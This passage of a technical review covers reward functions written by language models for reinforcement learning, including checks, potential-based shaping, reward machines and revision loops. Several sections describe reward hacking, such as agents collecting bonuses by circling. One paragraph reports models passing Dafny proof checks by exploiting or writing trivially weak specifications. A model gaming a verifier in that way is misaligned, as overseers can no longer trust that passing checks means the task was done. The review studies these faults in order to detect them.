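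Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on four simulated control tasks and on six in which groups of 6, 15 or 30 agents cooperate or chase others. It did better than methods that divide up the episode score without a language model. On some tasks it matched or beat agents trained on the environment's own reward for every step. They also measured how closely the components followed that reward, which LaRe had not seen:

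| Task | Number of raw state variables | Average correlation of raw variables | Average number of components | Average correlation of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

The components carry much more information about the reward than the raw variables. This is good evidence that a language model can pick out relevant quantities, but it doesn't show that the code computes them correctly. A component that measured the pelvis's height instead of the head's could still correlate well with the true reward, because the two usually rise together.

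The paper's other error figures cover only code that crashes. Without a trial run on stored states, 0% to 40% of the generated functions ran, depending on the task. All of them ran when the system returned error messages to the model until the code worked.

LaRe also includes a proof that learning from a few components can be more efficient than learning from all states and actions. The bound on the agent's total loss during learning grows with the number of distinct component values, not with the much larger number of state-action pairs. But the proof applies only if some function of the components gives the true reward exactly. If the language model leaves out something that matters, such as spilled water, this condition fails and no decoder can restore the missing information. The method also needs a trustworthy score for each episode. If that score omits the spill too, nothing trains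 the decoder to penalise it.

### What a direct test would look like

No published study appears to count silent errors in rewards written with and without decomposition. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), perhaps the closest, compares a single "flat" reward with a two-level version that separates the user's wishes about the order of subtasks from wishes about how to carry each one out. GPT-4o writes 24 candidates for each configuration. The paper checks whether the code is syntactically correct, whether the agent can still complete the task and whether its behaviour matches the specification. The last check can reveal the effects of some silent errors, but it does not count the errors or locate them in the code. It would miss an error that did not affect the trained policy, and a failure caused by poor exploration could look like a reward error.

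A direct experiment would give one language model the same tasks, interface descriptions and token budget under four conditions:

| | Test only the complete function | Test each component as well |
|---|---|---|
| Write everything in one call | A | B |
| Write each component in its own call | C | D |

Comparing A with C would show whether separate writing prevents errors, and comparing A with B would show whether separate testing finds them. ERFSL combines separate writing and testing, so its results can't isolate the effect of either. All four conditions should produce named components, since most systems already do. Some tasks should be long, with interactions between stages. The model should write each reward without feedback from training, so that differences in the search don't affect the error count.

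A program would then convert all the code to the same layout, and two people who don't know which condition produced each function would read it and record every silent error they find. They should separately label errors inside a component, errors in the weights, errors in how the components are combined, and missing requirements, because decomposition could reduce one kind while increasing another. The main result should be the share of functions with at least one error. Errors per component would be misleading, since splitting a function into more components lowers that figure even if the number of errors stays the same. Readers will miss some errors, so the researchers could also plant known ones and measure how many the readers find in each condition.

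The experiment would need many more functions than the 49 that Wang and colleagues read. If 40% of ordinary functions contain a silent error, detecting a fall to 20% takes about 80 functions per condition, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall to 30% takes about 360. Functions for the same task tend to share mistakes, so the required numbers would be higher, and adding tasks would help more than generating more functions for each one. Counting the errors requires no policy training, so most of the work would be reading the functions. Training policies under a sample of the faulty functions would then show which errors change the robot's behaviour.

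## What can be checked or guaranteed before a policy is trained?

Running a reward function on one state takes a fraction of a second, while training a policy under it can take hours, so errors found before training take much less time to fix. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, the August 2026 review of the field, sorts the evidence that a reward is sound into five levels.

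| Level | Question | Example of a check | Trained policy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Can the system read the code? | Syntax, variable names, data types | No |
| Execution | Does it run and return usable numbers? | Undefined or extreme values | No |
| Semantics | Does the reward rise with real progress? | Ranking successful and failed attempts | No, but some checks need recorded attempts |
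| Behaviour | Does a policy that maximises it do the task? | Training a policy and looking for loopholes | Yes, except in very small environments |
| Structure | Does the form of the reward rule out some errors? | Potential-based shaping, reward machines | No |

The levels of checking complement each other, and none replaces the others. A proof about a reward's structure doesn't show that the reward measures the right thing, and a high share of code that compiles and runs is evidence only about format and execution.

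### Does the code run?

Sun and colleagues measured how often generated reward code failed to run on 12 manipulation tasks, when GPT-4 was the usual model. The failure rate was 6% for Language to Rewards, where the model only sets numbers in predefined reward terms, 12% for their own system CARD, 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward. Many of the Text2Reward failures occurred because the code used undefined variables or didn't follow the template. CARD discards a function that crashes and requests a new one. The common alternative is to send the error message back to the model for repair, but Sun and colleagues warn that the model may change the reward's logic while fixing the crash.

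A short trial run can miss numerical problems that occur only in certain states. Suppose a reward for reaching a cube is 0.1 divided by the distance in metres. At the starting distance of 20 cm the reward is 0.5, so a one-step test passes. At 1 mm it is 100, and at zero distance many numerical libraries return infinity without stopping the program. A better test calls the function on states at the edges of the task, such as contact with the object, a fallen robot, an object off the table and the last step of an episode. If the function stores values between steps, it is also worth replaying the same episode twice, because a different total the second time means that values have carried over from the first.

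Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, rule out extreme values by design. Their system writes rewards for the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a "sparse" function for success and for disasters such as death, and a "dense" function for signals along the way. The system keeps only the sign of each:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 · sgn(dense)

The reward therefore lies between −1.1 and 1.1, whatever numbers the model chose, but this limit doesn't prevent reward flooding. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, eleven steps of dense reward are worth more than an immediate success.

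Execution checks are a poor guide to quality. In the button-pressing run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, all eight rewards passed them, but the trained policies' success rates ranged from 89% to 0%. The benchmark team used a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Part of the spread may therefore reflect how easily that algorithm could learn from each reward, which is hard to judge from the code, so the 0% doesn't prove that the worst reward described the wrong task.

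### A second model as critic

Auto MC-Reward requires GPT-4 to begin each reward function with comments that explain its design. A second GPT-4 prompt, the Reward Critic, then checks the code against the comments, the required format and facts about the game. If the code fails this check, the first model revises it. This can happen up to three times before training.

Li and colleagues tested the critic on a task where the agent searches for diamond ore underground. Adding the critic raised the success rate from 35.1% to 40.5%. When the system also analysed failed attempts after training, the increase was smaller, from 43.1% to 45.2%, perhaps because the analysis led the system to correct some of the same mistakes.

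The paper gives an example of a silent error that a critic could catch. A penalty for approaching lava might look for a block called "magma", while the game data list it as "lava". The code runs, but the penalty never applies to lava. A critic with the list of block names can find this mistake by reading the code.

Mistakes that depend on what an agent will do are harder to see before training. One reward in the diamond task encouraged the agent to keep moving, and the trained agent collected it by going back and forth. Only the analysis of its attempts revealed the problem. The critic was also the same model as the writer, so the two were probably prone to some of the same errors.

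### Ranking recorded attempts

A reward can also be tested on recorded attempts, without training anything new. CARD stores the attempts of policies that it trained in earlier rounds and checks whether a revised reward scores the successful ones above the failed ones. For an attempt τ with |τ| steps, it computes

m(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ γᵗrₜ

Sun and colleagues call a reward order-preserving if the lowest m among the successes is higher than the highest m among the failures. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if at least about 80% of the comparisons are correct. If the reward fails, CARD skips training and gives the model the share of correct comparisons and the details of two attempts. The test can't be used in the first round because there are no stored attempts yet.

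Dividing by the number of steps can hide the fact that a reward favours failure. Sun and colleagues do it because episodes often end on success, so a long failure could otherwise outscore a short success merely by lasting longer. But the learner maximises the total, so if a long failure has the higher total, the reward favours failing. In the key-and-door puzzle with the bonus for forward moves, a solution returned about 0.99 in 18 steps and walking in wide circles returned 1.6 in 640 steps. The averages per step are 0.055 and 0.0025, so the reward would easily pass CARD's test even with the circling attempt in the store.

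Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use total return instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the ranking of attempts under a reward agrees with a person's ranking:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank correlation. P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

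Their example is a self-driving car that receives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver that completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours this driver over a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking of these four options agrees with most people's on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The error is in the size of the crash penalty, and raising it above 90 would rank the parked car ahead of the risky driver.

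Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid world. The practitioners picked the function that trained better policies in 65% of cases without the coefficient and 93% with it. The test was favourable because the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same score that later decided which policies were better. A real expert would need time to produce the ranking and might make mistakes.

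In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with real human judgements. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw both returns and the expert's preference for each of 15 pairs of attempts, but only six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, which is possible with five people only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The result is encouraging but depends on very few people.

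Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Training a policy after every change would have been impractical.

### A flawed reward that passes

Ranking tests can find only the flaws that affect the recorded attempts. Suppose a robot should lift a cube, and the reward at each step should be the cube's height, but the code mistakenly uses the gripper's height. The table gives average heights over attempts of equal length.

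| Attempt | Cube height (intended) | Gripper height (coded) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cube and holds it | 16 cm | 18 cm |
| Lifts the cube but drops it | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| Pushes the cube along the table | 0 cm | 3 cm |
| Stops low, just short of the cube | 0 cm | 2 cm |
| *Not recorded:* raises the empty gripper | 0 cm | 40 cm |

The flawed reward ranks the four recorded attempts in the order most people would choose. It passes CARD's test and has an alignment coefficient of 1. But the best policy under this reward is to raise the empty gripper as high as possible. If the recorded attempts included one like that and a person ranked it last, the coefficient would fall to 0.2 and the reward would also fail CARD's test.

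Stored attempts often don't include the behavior that would expose a new loophole in a revised reward, because they come from policies trained under earlier rewards. For example, if a revision mistakenly rewards raising an empty gripper and the earlier rewards gave nothing for it, earlier training would not have encouraged that behavior.

For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a varied set of attempts, and they generate theirs with agents partly trained under different rewards. In the food-and-water world, coefficients computed from 12 attempts closely matched those from 1,200. A robot with many joints can misbehave in far more ways, so 12 attempts may not be enough for it.

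### Pairs of states that differ in one fact

The review also suggests testing pairs of states that differ in one relevant fact. In a simulator, a program can copy a state, change one variable and compare the two rewards. For the cube, such a test might be:

```python
held  = make_state(gripper_z=0.20, cube_z=0.20)
empty = make_state(gripper_z=0.20, cube_z=0.02)
assert reward(held) > reward(empty)
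```

The reward that uses the gripper's height gives both states the same value, so it fails the test, which exposes the flaw without needing a recorded attempt that exploits it. The opposite test changes something irrelevant, such as where in the room the robot stands, and checks that the reward stays the same. Comparing a pair of states with and without lava nearby would reveal the "magma" mistake.

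Someone has to choose the right facts to vary, and a model that misread the task when writing the reward may repeat the mistake when writing the tests. Checking single states also misses rewards that build up over time. In the key-and-door puzzle, a bonus of 0.02 for a forward move looks harmless next to a reward of about 1 for reaching the goal, but over hundreds of steps the bonuses can add up to more than the goal reward.

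### Distance from a known reward

If an environment already has a trusted reward, a generated one can be compared with it directly. EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this without training a policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since that kind of extra reward doesn't change the best policy:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

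The expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in scale, a constant or shaping, and about 0.71 between unrelated rewards, which have ρ = 0.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the distances of 0.2 to 0.3 from the human-written reference correspond to correlations of about 0.92 to 0.82. Revision rarely reduced these distances. Across 40 combinations of four systems and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one case and rose in ten. On four simple control tasks, only CARD's rewards moved closer to the reference, mainly on two tasks where its first attempts had been barely closer than random rewards.

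The correlation between distance and benchmark-score rank was only −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on the control tasks, although it reached −0.4 or 0.4 on individual tasks.

The benchmark's transitions came from policies that could already do the task, which may partly explain why closeness to the reference reward predicted the score so poorly. When such a policy lifts a cube, the gripper and the cube rise together, so a reward based on the wrong one would look close to the correct reward. EPIC would miss this error, as would a ranking of recorded attempts. The reference is also only one person's way of rewarding the task, and another reward may be easier to learn from. For a new task, there is usually no reference.

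### Why shaping pays nothing for walking in circles

Potential-based shaping gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any sample of attempts. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising each state is, and adds this reward to every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

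Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Muslimani and colleagues use this derivation to show that shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours that start from the same distribution of states. It changes their expected returns by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

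Without discounting, the shaping rewards along any path that leaves a state and returns to it sum to zero. Suppose the potential Φ is 0 at state A and 0.5 at state B, which is nearer the goal. Moving from A to B adds 0.5 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 0.5. A plain bonus of 0.5 for getting closer, with no matching penalty for moving away, would add 0.5 for every round trip.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop can add up to a small nonzero total. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still one metre away earns 0.01 per step, or a discounted total of 1 if it stays there forever. But a robot that goes straight to the goal and stays there also earns a discounted total of 1 from shaping, so standing still brings no advantage.

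Penalizing backward steps isn't enough, because the penalty has to match the reward for covering the same distance forward. In its tree-finding task, Auto MC-Reward gives a positive reward for getting closer and a negative one for moving away, but it uses only the sign of the change in distance. In principle, an agent could gain 0.3 by approaching in three short steps and lose only 0.1 by retreating the same distance in one long step.

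When episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) can differ between behaviours, so the guarantee requires the potential to be 0 in every terminal state. Suppose γ is 0.99, Φ is 0 at the start and 5 beside the goal, and a crash gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. A robot that crashes beside the goal on its tenth step loses about 0.9 after discounting but gains 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, from shaping. Its total of about 3.6 is higher than the 0 it would get by standing at the start. If the potential is 0 after the crash, the shaping reward on the final step cancels what the robot gained on the way, and its total is again about −0.9.

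Generated code can easily get this detail wrong. The review notes that models mishandle terminal states, including by confusing a task that has ended with a simulation that has reached its time limit.

### Progress functions as potentials

A language model can write the potential instead of the whole reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, present a system called PRM4RL that does this. GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks, writes a function that works out the current subtask from the state, and writes a progress function Φ for the whole task. The reward is

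R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if s′ is a success

The paper includes a theorem that this reward has the same best policies as the success bonus alone. The formula has no separate rule for the final step, so an implementation must prevent the potential left over at the end from favouring the wrong endings.

PRM4RL succeeded nearly every time on two long tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. The policy also received a description of its current subtask, so the shaping may not explain all of the difference.

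Using a generated function as a potential makes its mistakes less harmful. If Φ measures the height of the gripper instead of the cube, the robot earns some reward for raising an empty gripper but no net reward for keeping it raised. The best policy is still to lift the cube and collect the bonus, although the mistake can slow learning, perhaps so much that the robot never finds that policy. The guarantee doesn't cover the success test, so if that test also uses the gripper's height, shaping preserves the wrong objective.

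### Reward machines written by language models

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that tracks the stages of a task and gives reward on transitions between them. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues) defines it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is the set of stages, u₀ is the first stage and F is the set of final stages. AP is a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the agent has the key". The functions δᵤ and δᵣ give the next stage and the reward, based on the current stage and which statements are true. A separate labelling function uses the simulator's state to determine which statements are true.

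A machine for the key-and-door puzzle could look like this:

| Stage | Event | Reward | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent picks up the key | 0.2 | Has key |
| Has key | Agent opens the door | 0.25 | Door open |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | 1 | Finished |

No transition leads back to an earlier stage, so the agent can collect each reward at most once and the total can't exceed 1.45. A program can confirm this from the table alone. If a model adds a transition from "Has key" back to "No key" when the agent drops the key, the agent can earn a reward of 0.2 each time it picks the key up and drops it. A simple graph search finds this loop without running the simulator. A penalty of 0.2 for dropping the key would cancel the gain.

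In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) use language models to write reward machines from a task description and an image. One model writes the stages, the labelling functions in Python and a short instruction for each stage, and another criticises the result over several rounds. A person can also approve or correct it. With machines written by GPT-4o, an agent learned three hard MiniGrid puzzles almost perfectly, while the comparison methods made no progress. In one puzzle, the agent has to find a key that opens the way to a second key.

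In the same paper, several open models wrote machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks, and another language model judged whether the machines were correct. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small did better on the stages than on the labelling code. A model's judgement is weaker evidence than a proof or the results of training an agent.

Checks on the automaton don't cover the labelling code. If the function for "has the key" returns true whenever the agent stands next to the key, the table above still passes every graph check. The agent then collects 0.2 without picking up the key, and the machine advances to the door stage even though the agent can't open the door. The stages may also be wrong, for example if the list omits a ball that blocks the door. *ARM-FM* mentions a guarantee that the rewards preserve the best policy of the original task, but it applies to well-designed machines, so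 somebody still has to check the design.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* replaces the labelling code with classifiers trained on 350 labelled attempts in a robot-arm simulator. This avoids coding mistakes but introduces classification errors. Because a reward machine gives a robot no signal until it happens to trigger an event, the paper also adds potential-based shaping built from estimates of how close the robot is to each event.

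### Proofs about reward code

No published work appears to model-check generated reward code or prove properties of it, although some useful properties would be feasible to prove. In the cube reward shown earlier, each of the two components is at most 1 and their weights add up to 1, so the reward is at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from waiting forever is therefore at most 100. If the designer adds a bonus above 100 for finishing, a robot one step from the end never gains by waiting. A program could derive such bounds from the code and reject a bonus that is too small.

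In very small environments, a program can compute the best policy exactly. For a given placement of food and water, a 4 × 4 version of the food-and-water world has only 64 states, because the agent can be in any of 16 positions, hungry or not, and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues used exact solutions to find the faults in rewards that people had written for that world. The same calculation isn't feasible for a robot with continuous joint angles.

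The closest proposals do not provide proofs. *ARM-FM* leaves the formal verification of its machines to future work. The review suggests, also as future work, that language models write rewards in a restricted language, which a trusted compiler would turn into code. Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, offer what they call an informal "feasibility certificate", but it comes from testing trained policies. A policy must meet all of the user's requirements in more than 70% of evaluations, so a certified policy may still violate requirements in the rest.

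Work on ordinary programs suggests that models could pass proof checks by exploiting or writing weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that had to write the specifications itself learned to write ones so weak that they were trivially true.

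A proof about a reward would likewise depend on its specification. A program might prove that the reward always rises with a variable called `cube_height`. The proof would still hold even if an earlier line of code had stored the gripper's height in that variable.

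## Can training results show what is wrong and help the model repair it?

Checks before training can miss faults that depend on what the agent learns to do. A short training run can expose such a fault, but the language model still has to work out the cause before it can repair the code. Wang and colleagues built a system that uses simple rules to diagnose a named fault from the training results, then sends the diagnosis to the model with a request for a revision. Success rose sharply on two tasks, but the control experiments link this gain more clearly to a fixed list of common mistakes than to the diagnosis.

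### What reward and success show together

The rules use two numbers from a short trial: the average reward per episode, including the generated bonuses, and the success rate.

| Pattern | Condition | Warning to the model |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, low success | Reward above 0.5, success below 20% | Possible reward hacking |
| Low reward, low success | Reward below 0.1, success below 10% | Bonuses too weak |
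| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with a gain of less than 5 points after more than 1,000 episodes | Learning is stuck |

High reward with low success often means the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task, as when it walked in circles in the key-and-door puzzle, but an agent that is halfway through learning produces the same pattern. Suppose a function gives 0.5 once for picking up the key and 0.5 once for opening the door. An agent that always does both but has not yet found the goal has an average reward of 1.0 and no successes. This triggers the warning, although the agent may only need more training. With bonuses of 0.2 and 0.25, the same behaviour gives an average reward of 0.45 and does not trigger the warning.

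Low reward with low success has even more possible causes. The bonuses may be too small, they may depend on a field that doesn't exist, or penalties may cancel them out. The reward may also be sound, but the agent hasn't yet reached the event that triggers a bonus. These causes need different repairs, since increasing a bonus does nothing if the code never awards it. A log of each component, as in Eureka's reflection, narrows the search, but it can't show whether a bonus is absent because its field doesn't exist or because the event hasn't happened.

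### From a trial run to a revised reward

The full procedure for the MiniGrid puzzles is:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function, and a program checks that it runs.
2. A policy trains under it for 500 episodes.
3. If the success rate is at least 95%, the function goes straight to full training.
4. Otherwise the model receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings from the rules and a fixed list of common mistakes. It then rewrites the function.
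5. After at most three revisions, a new policy trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes under the latest function.

The three items in the fixed list are an instruction to the model not to add per-step bonuses, a reminder that action numbers are not directions, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small.

Wang and colleagues report one run on DoorKey-8×8 in detail. It began with the reward function that paid 0.01 per step for holding the key, which led to a 29% success rate in its trial. The model removed that bonus and added one for reaching new areas, and success rose to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses and further exploration bonuses raised it to 78%. The last revision dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long. The final policy succeeded 99% of the time, though it had six times as much training as the trial policies.

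None of the three rules applies to any of these trials under the published thresholds. The success rate was always above 20%, and a 500-episode trial is too short for the plateau rule. The model must have found the per-step bonus by reading its own code, probably with help from the list.

### Results over ten seeds

The table compares average success with one-shot rewards and with revised ones.

| Task | One-shot | After revision |
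|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap (corrected) | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| FourRooms | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| MultiRoom | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The LavaGap figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects how it counts successes. The first version gave 64.3% and 88.8%. After the correction, both kinds of generated reward do worse than training without shaping, which reaches 64.4%.

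The KeyCorridor result is less reliable than the DoorKey one. One seed ended at 19% and another at 50%, so the other eight must have averaged almost 100%. Four smaller reruns of the same procedure all scored lower, with 71% and 40% in the two three-seed runs and 53% and 55% in the two five-seed runs.

Revision also uses up to 1,500 extra episodes for the trials. To check whether extra training explained the gains, Wang and colleagues trained policies under one-shot rewards for 4,500 episodes. This made no difference on DoorKey-8×8 (57.9%). On KeyCorridor it raised success to 54.8%, closing about 40% of the gap with revised rewards. The comparison slightly favors one-shot rewards, because the final policy under a revised reward trains from scratch for only 3,000 episodes.

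### The list of faults or the diagnosis?

Two controls changed what the model received after each trial:

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% ± 38.9 | 11.5% ± 10.1 |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% ± 30.6 | 70.7% ± 42.9 |
| Numbers, fixed list and diagnosis | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 86.7% ± 28.5 |

The top and bottom rows differ in both the list and the diagnosis, so diagnosis alone may not explain the large gap between them. On KeyCorridor, adding the list raised success by 59 points (95% interval 32 to 84). Adding the diagnosis raised it by a further 16 points, but the interval runs from −14 to 47, so the true effect could be zero. On DoorKey-8×8, neither addition had a statistically clear effect. The 10-point gain from diagnosis comes almost entirely from one seed, which reached 1% with the list alone and 100% with the diagnosis. The other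 nine seeds averaged about 97% without the diagnosis. The diagnosis may have fixed the one failing seed, but the improvement could also be luck.

If most of the benefit of revision comes from the list of checks, the model could be given that list from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a full description of the interface and a list of checks in the first prompt, then comparing one-shot rewards with revised ones. They used three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten seeds per comparison may be too few to detect a moderate benefit, but the large gains in the main results are probably due in large part to the sparse first prompt.

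### Revising one reward or choosing among several

Writing three functions independently and keeping the one with the best trial uses the same number of episodes as revision. This gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Revision also reached 24.3% on UnlockPickup and had higher averages on the other two tasks, but neither of those differences is statistically clear.

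Another control combined the two ideas. Haiku wrote two functions, revised the better one twice using only the numbers from its trial, and kept the best of the four. All versions had the fuller first prompt. This control averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. Again, there was no clear statistical difference.

Both alternatives keep the reward function that did best in its trial. The diagnostic procedure always continues with the latest revision, even if an earlier one did better, and its third revision goes into full training without a trial. The procedure could easily be changed to keep the best version so far.

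### When the diagnosis misfires

To see which rules mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, with three seeds per version.

| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 93% | 71% |
| Without the reward-hacking rule | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-bonus rule | 64% | 100% |
| Without the plateau rule | 97% | 18% |

They interpret the rise from 71% to 100% as a sign that the reward-hacking rule raises false alarms on KeyCorridor, so that the model "repairs" rewards that were working. This is plausible, but with only three seeds, the 29-point rise could also be chance. In the last row, the version without the plateau rule scored 53 points lower, which must be chance because that rule cannot apply in a 500-episode trial.

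A separate test varied the reward cutoff at which the reward-hacking rule applies, with up to five seeds per setting. A higher cutoff should help if false alarms were the main problem. As the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 80% to 94% to 99%, but success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% to 53% to 48%.

The length of the trial may matter more. KeyCorridor reached 100% on all three seeds with 800 episodes, compared with an average of 40% with 500. A longer trial gives a slow but sound reward more time to show progress before the model changes it.

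The rule misfired most clearly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running robots. These tasks have no success test, so the success field is always false and the rule calculates a success rate of zero. The average reward on HalfCheetah is around 2,000, so every trial triggered a reward-hacking warning, and the model responded by removing components that had been helping.

Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares the average return in the two halves of a trial. The model gets a warning if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but performance hardly improved. HalfCheetah reached a return of 2,215, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards, and Hopper reached 472. Training Hopper on the simulator's own reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its return from 453 to 882, so it needed more training, which no revision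 of the reward could have shown.

### Tuning the weights before blaming the components

A poor training result can mean that a reward component is wrong or only that its weight is. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* reports that language models often misjudge which. In 75% of the cases where Eureka's search made performance worse, the model had changed only the weights. In some runs it alternated between the same few settings without progress. The paper reports that performance fell during the search on 23% of tasks with Eureka and 1% with its own system, URDP. The suite has only nine tasks, so these percentages presumably count runs or rounds.

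URDP separates the choice of reward components from the choice of their weights. The language model writes the components, and Bayesian optimisation searches for good weights. The model sees the results and revises the components only after this search. If performance is still poor after the weight search, the components are a more likely cause.

URDP also compares the model's drafts with one another before training. A component's uncertainty is

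U = 1 − (number of drafts with a closely similar component) / (number of drafts)

With 16 drafts, a component that appears in 12 of them has an uncertainty of 0.25, and one that appears in a single draft has 0.94. The system discards drafts that have the same components as another draft, and spends more of the weight search on drafts with unusual components. A component with high uncertainty can still be useful. For example, a rare penalty on spinning speed improved learning in a task where a robot hand turns an object. All the drafts may also share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that a component is right.

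With the same number of policy trainings, URDP reached 67.5% success on 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. On six robot-arm tasks, URDP reached 79.2%, compared with 44.9% for Eureka. Results were worse when the language model, rather than a numerical optimiser, tuned the weights and the rest of URDP stayed the same. This supports using the optimiser for the weights, but it doesn't show how often the reward components were correct.

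### Learning which components affect success

*Causal Reward World Models* presents CRWM, which learns from deliberate changes to the weights of reward components. These changes test a component's contribution more directly than the correlations in MLREF do. In one example, raising the grasping weight from 0.15 to 0.5 with the other weights unchanged raised the score from 0.19 to 0.42.

The researchers took about 140 reward functions for 14 tasks with robot hands and trained policies under 30 sets of weights for each function, or 4,200 policies in all. CRWM uses the results to build a graph of which components influence which others and which influence the final score. For a new task, the language model receives this graph as a list and gives zero weight to any component with no path to the score. It writes 16 candidate rewards and gets no feedback from training.

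In one case that motivated the design, an agent had to open a pair of scissors. A component rewarded it for having the scissors open, so it held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward.

On six tasks not used to build the graph, policies trained under CRWM's rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average, about as often as those from URDP's repeated searches. When the language model guessed the graph from the task description, the success rate was only 9%. The measured effects therefore matter much more than the instruction to think about causes. A wrong graph can also do harm by leading the model to delete useful components.

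The 4,200 training runs took about 50 hours on eight GPUs. Eureka needed four rounds of revision per task, each taking about an hour on the same hardware, so CRWM saves time only after roughly 13 new tasks. CRWM works only for tasks whose components are already in its collection, which has none for liquids or soft objects.

CRWM's way of removing components may also discard ones the designer wants. Suppose the score measures whether a pot reaches the right height but not whether its contents spill. A component for holding the pot level may not affect that score, and CRWM would then prompt the model to leave it out.

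### Why the winning score is too high

A search that trains several policies and keeps the reward with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good. Its score then overstates how well the reward will do next time. This is known as the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its expected size when all the candidates face a fresh test:

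overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ_K

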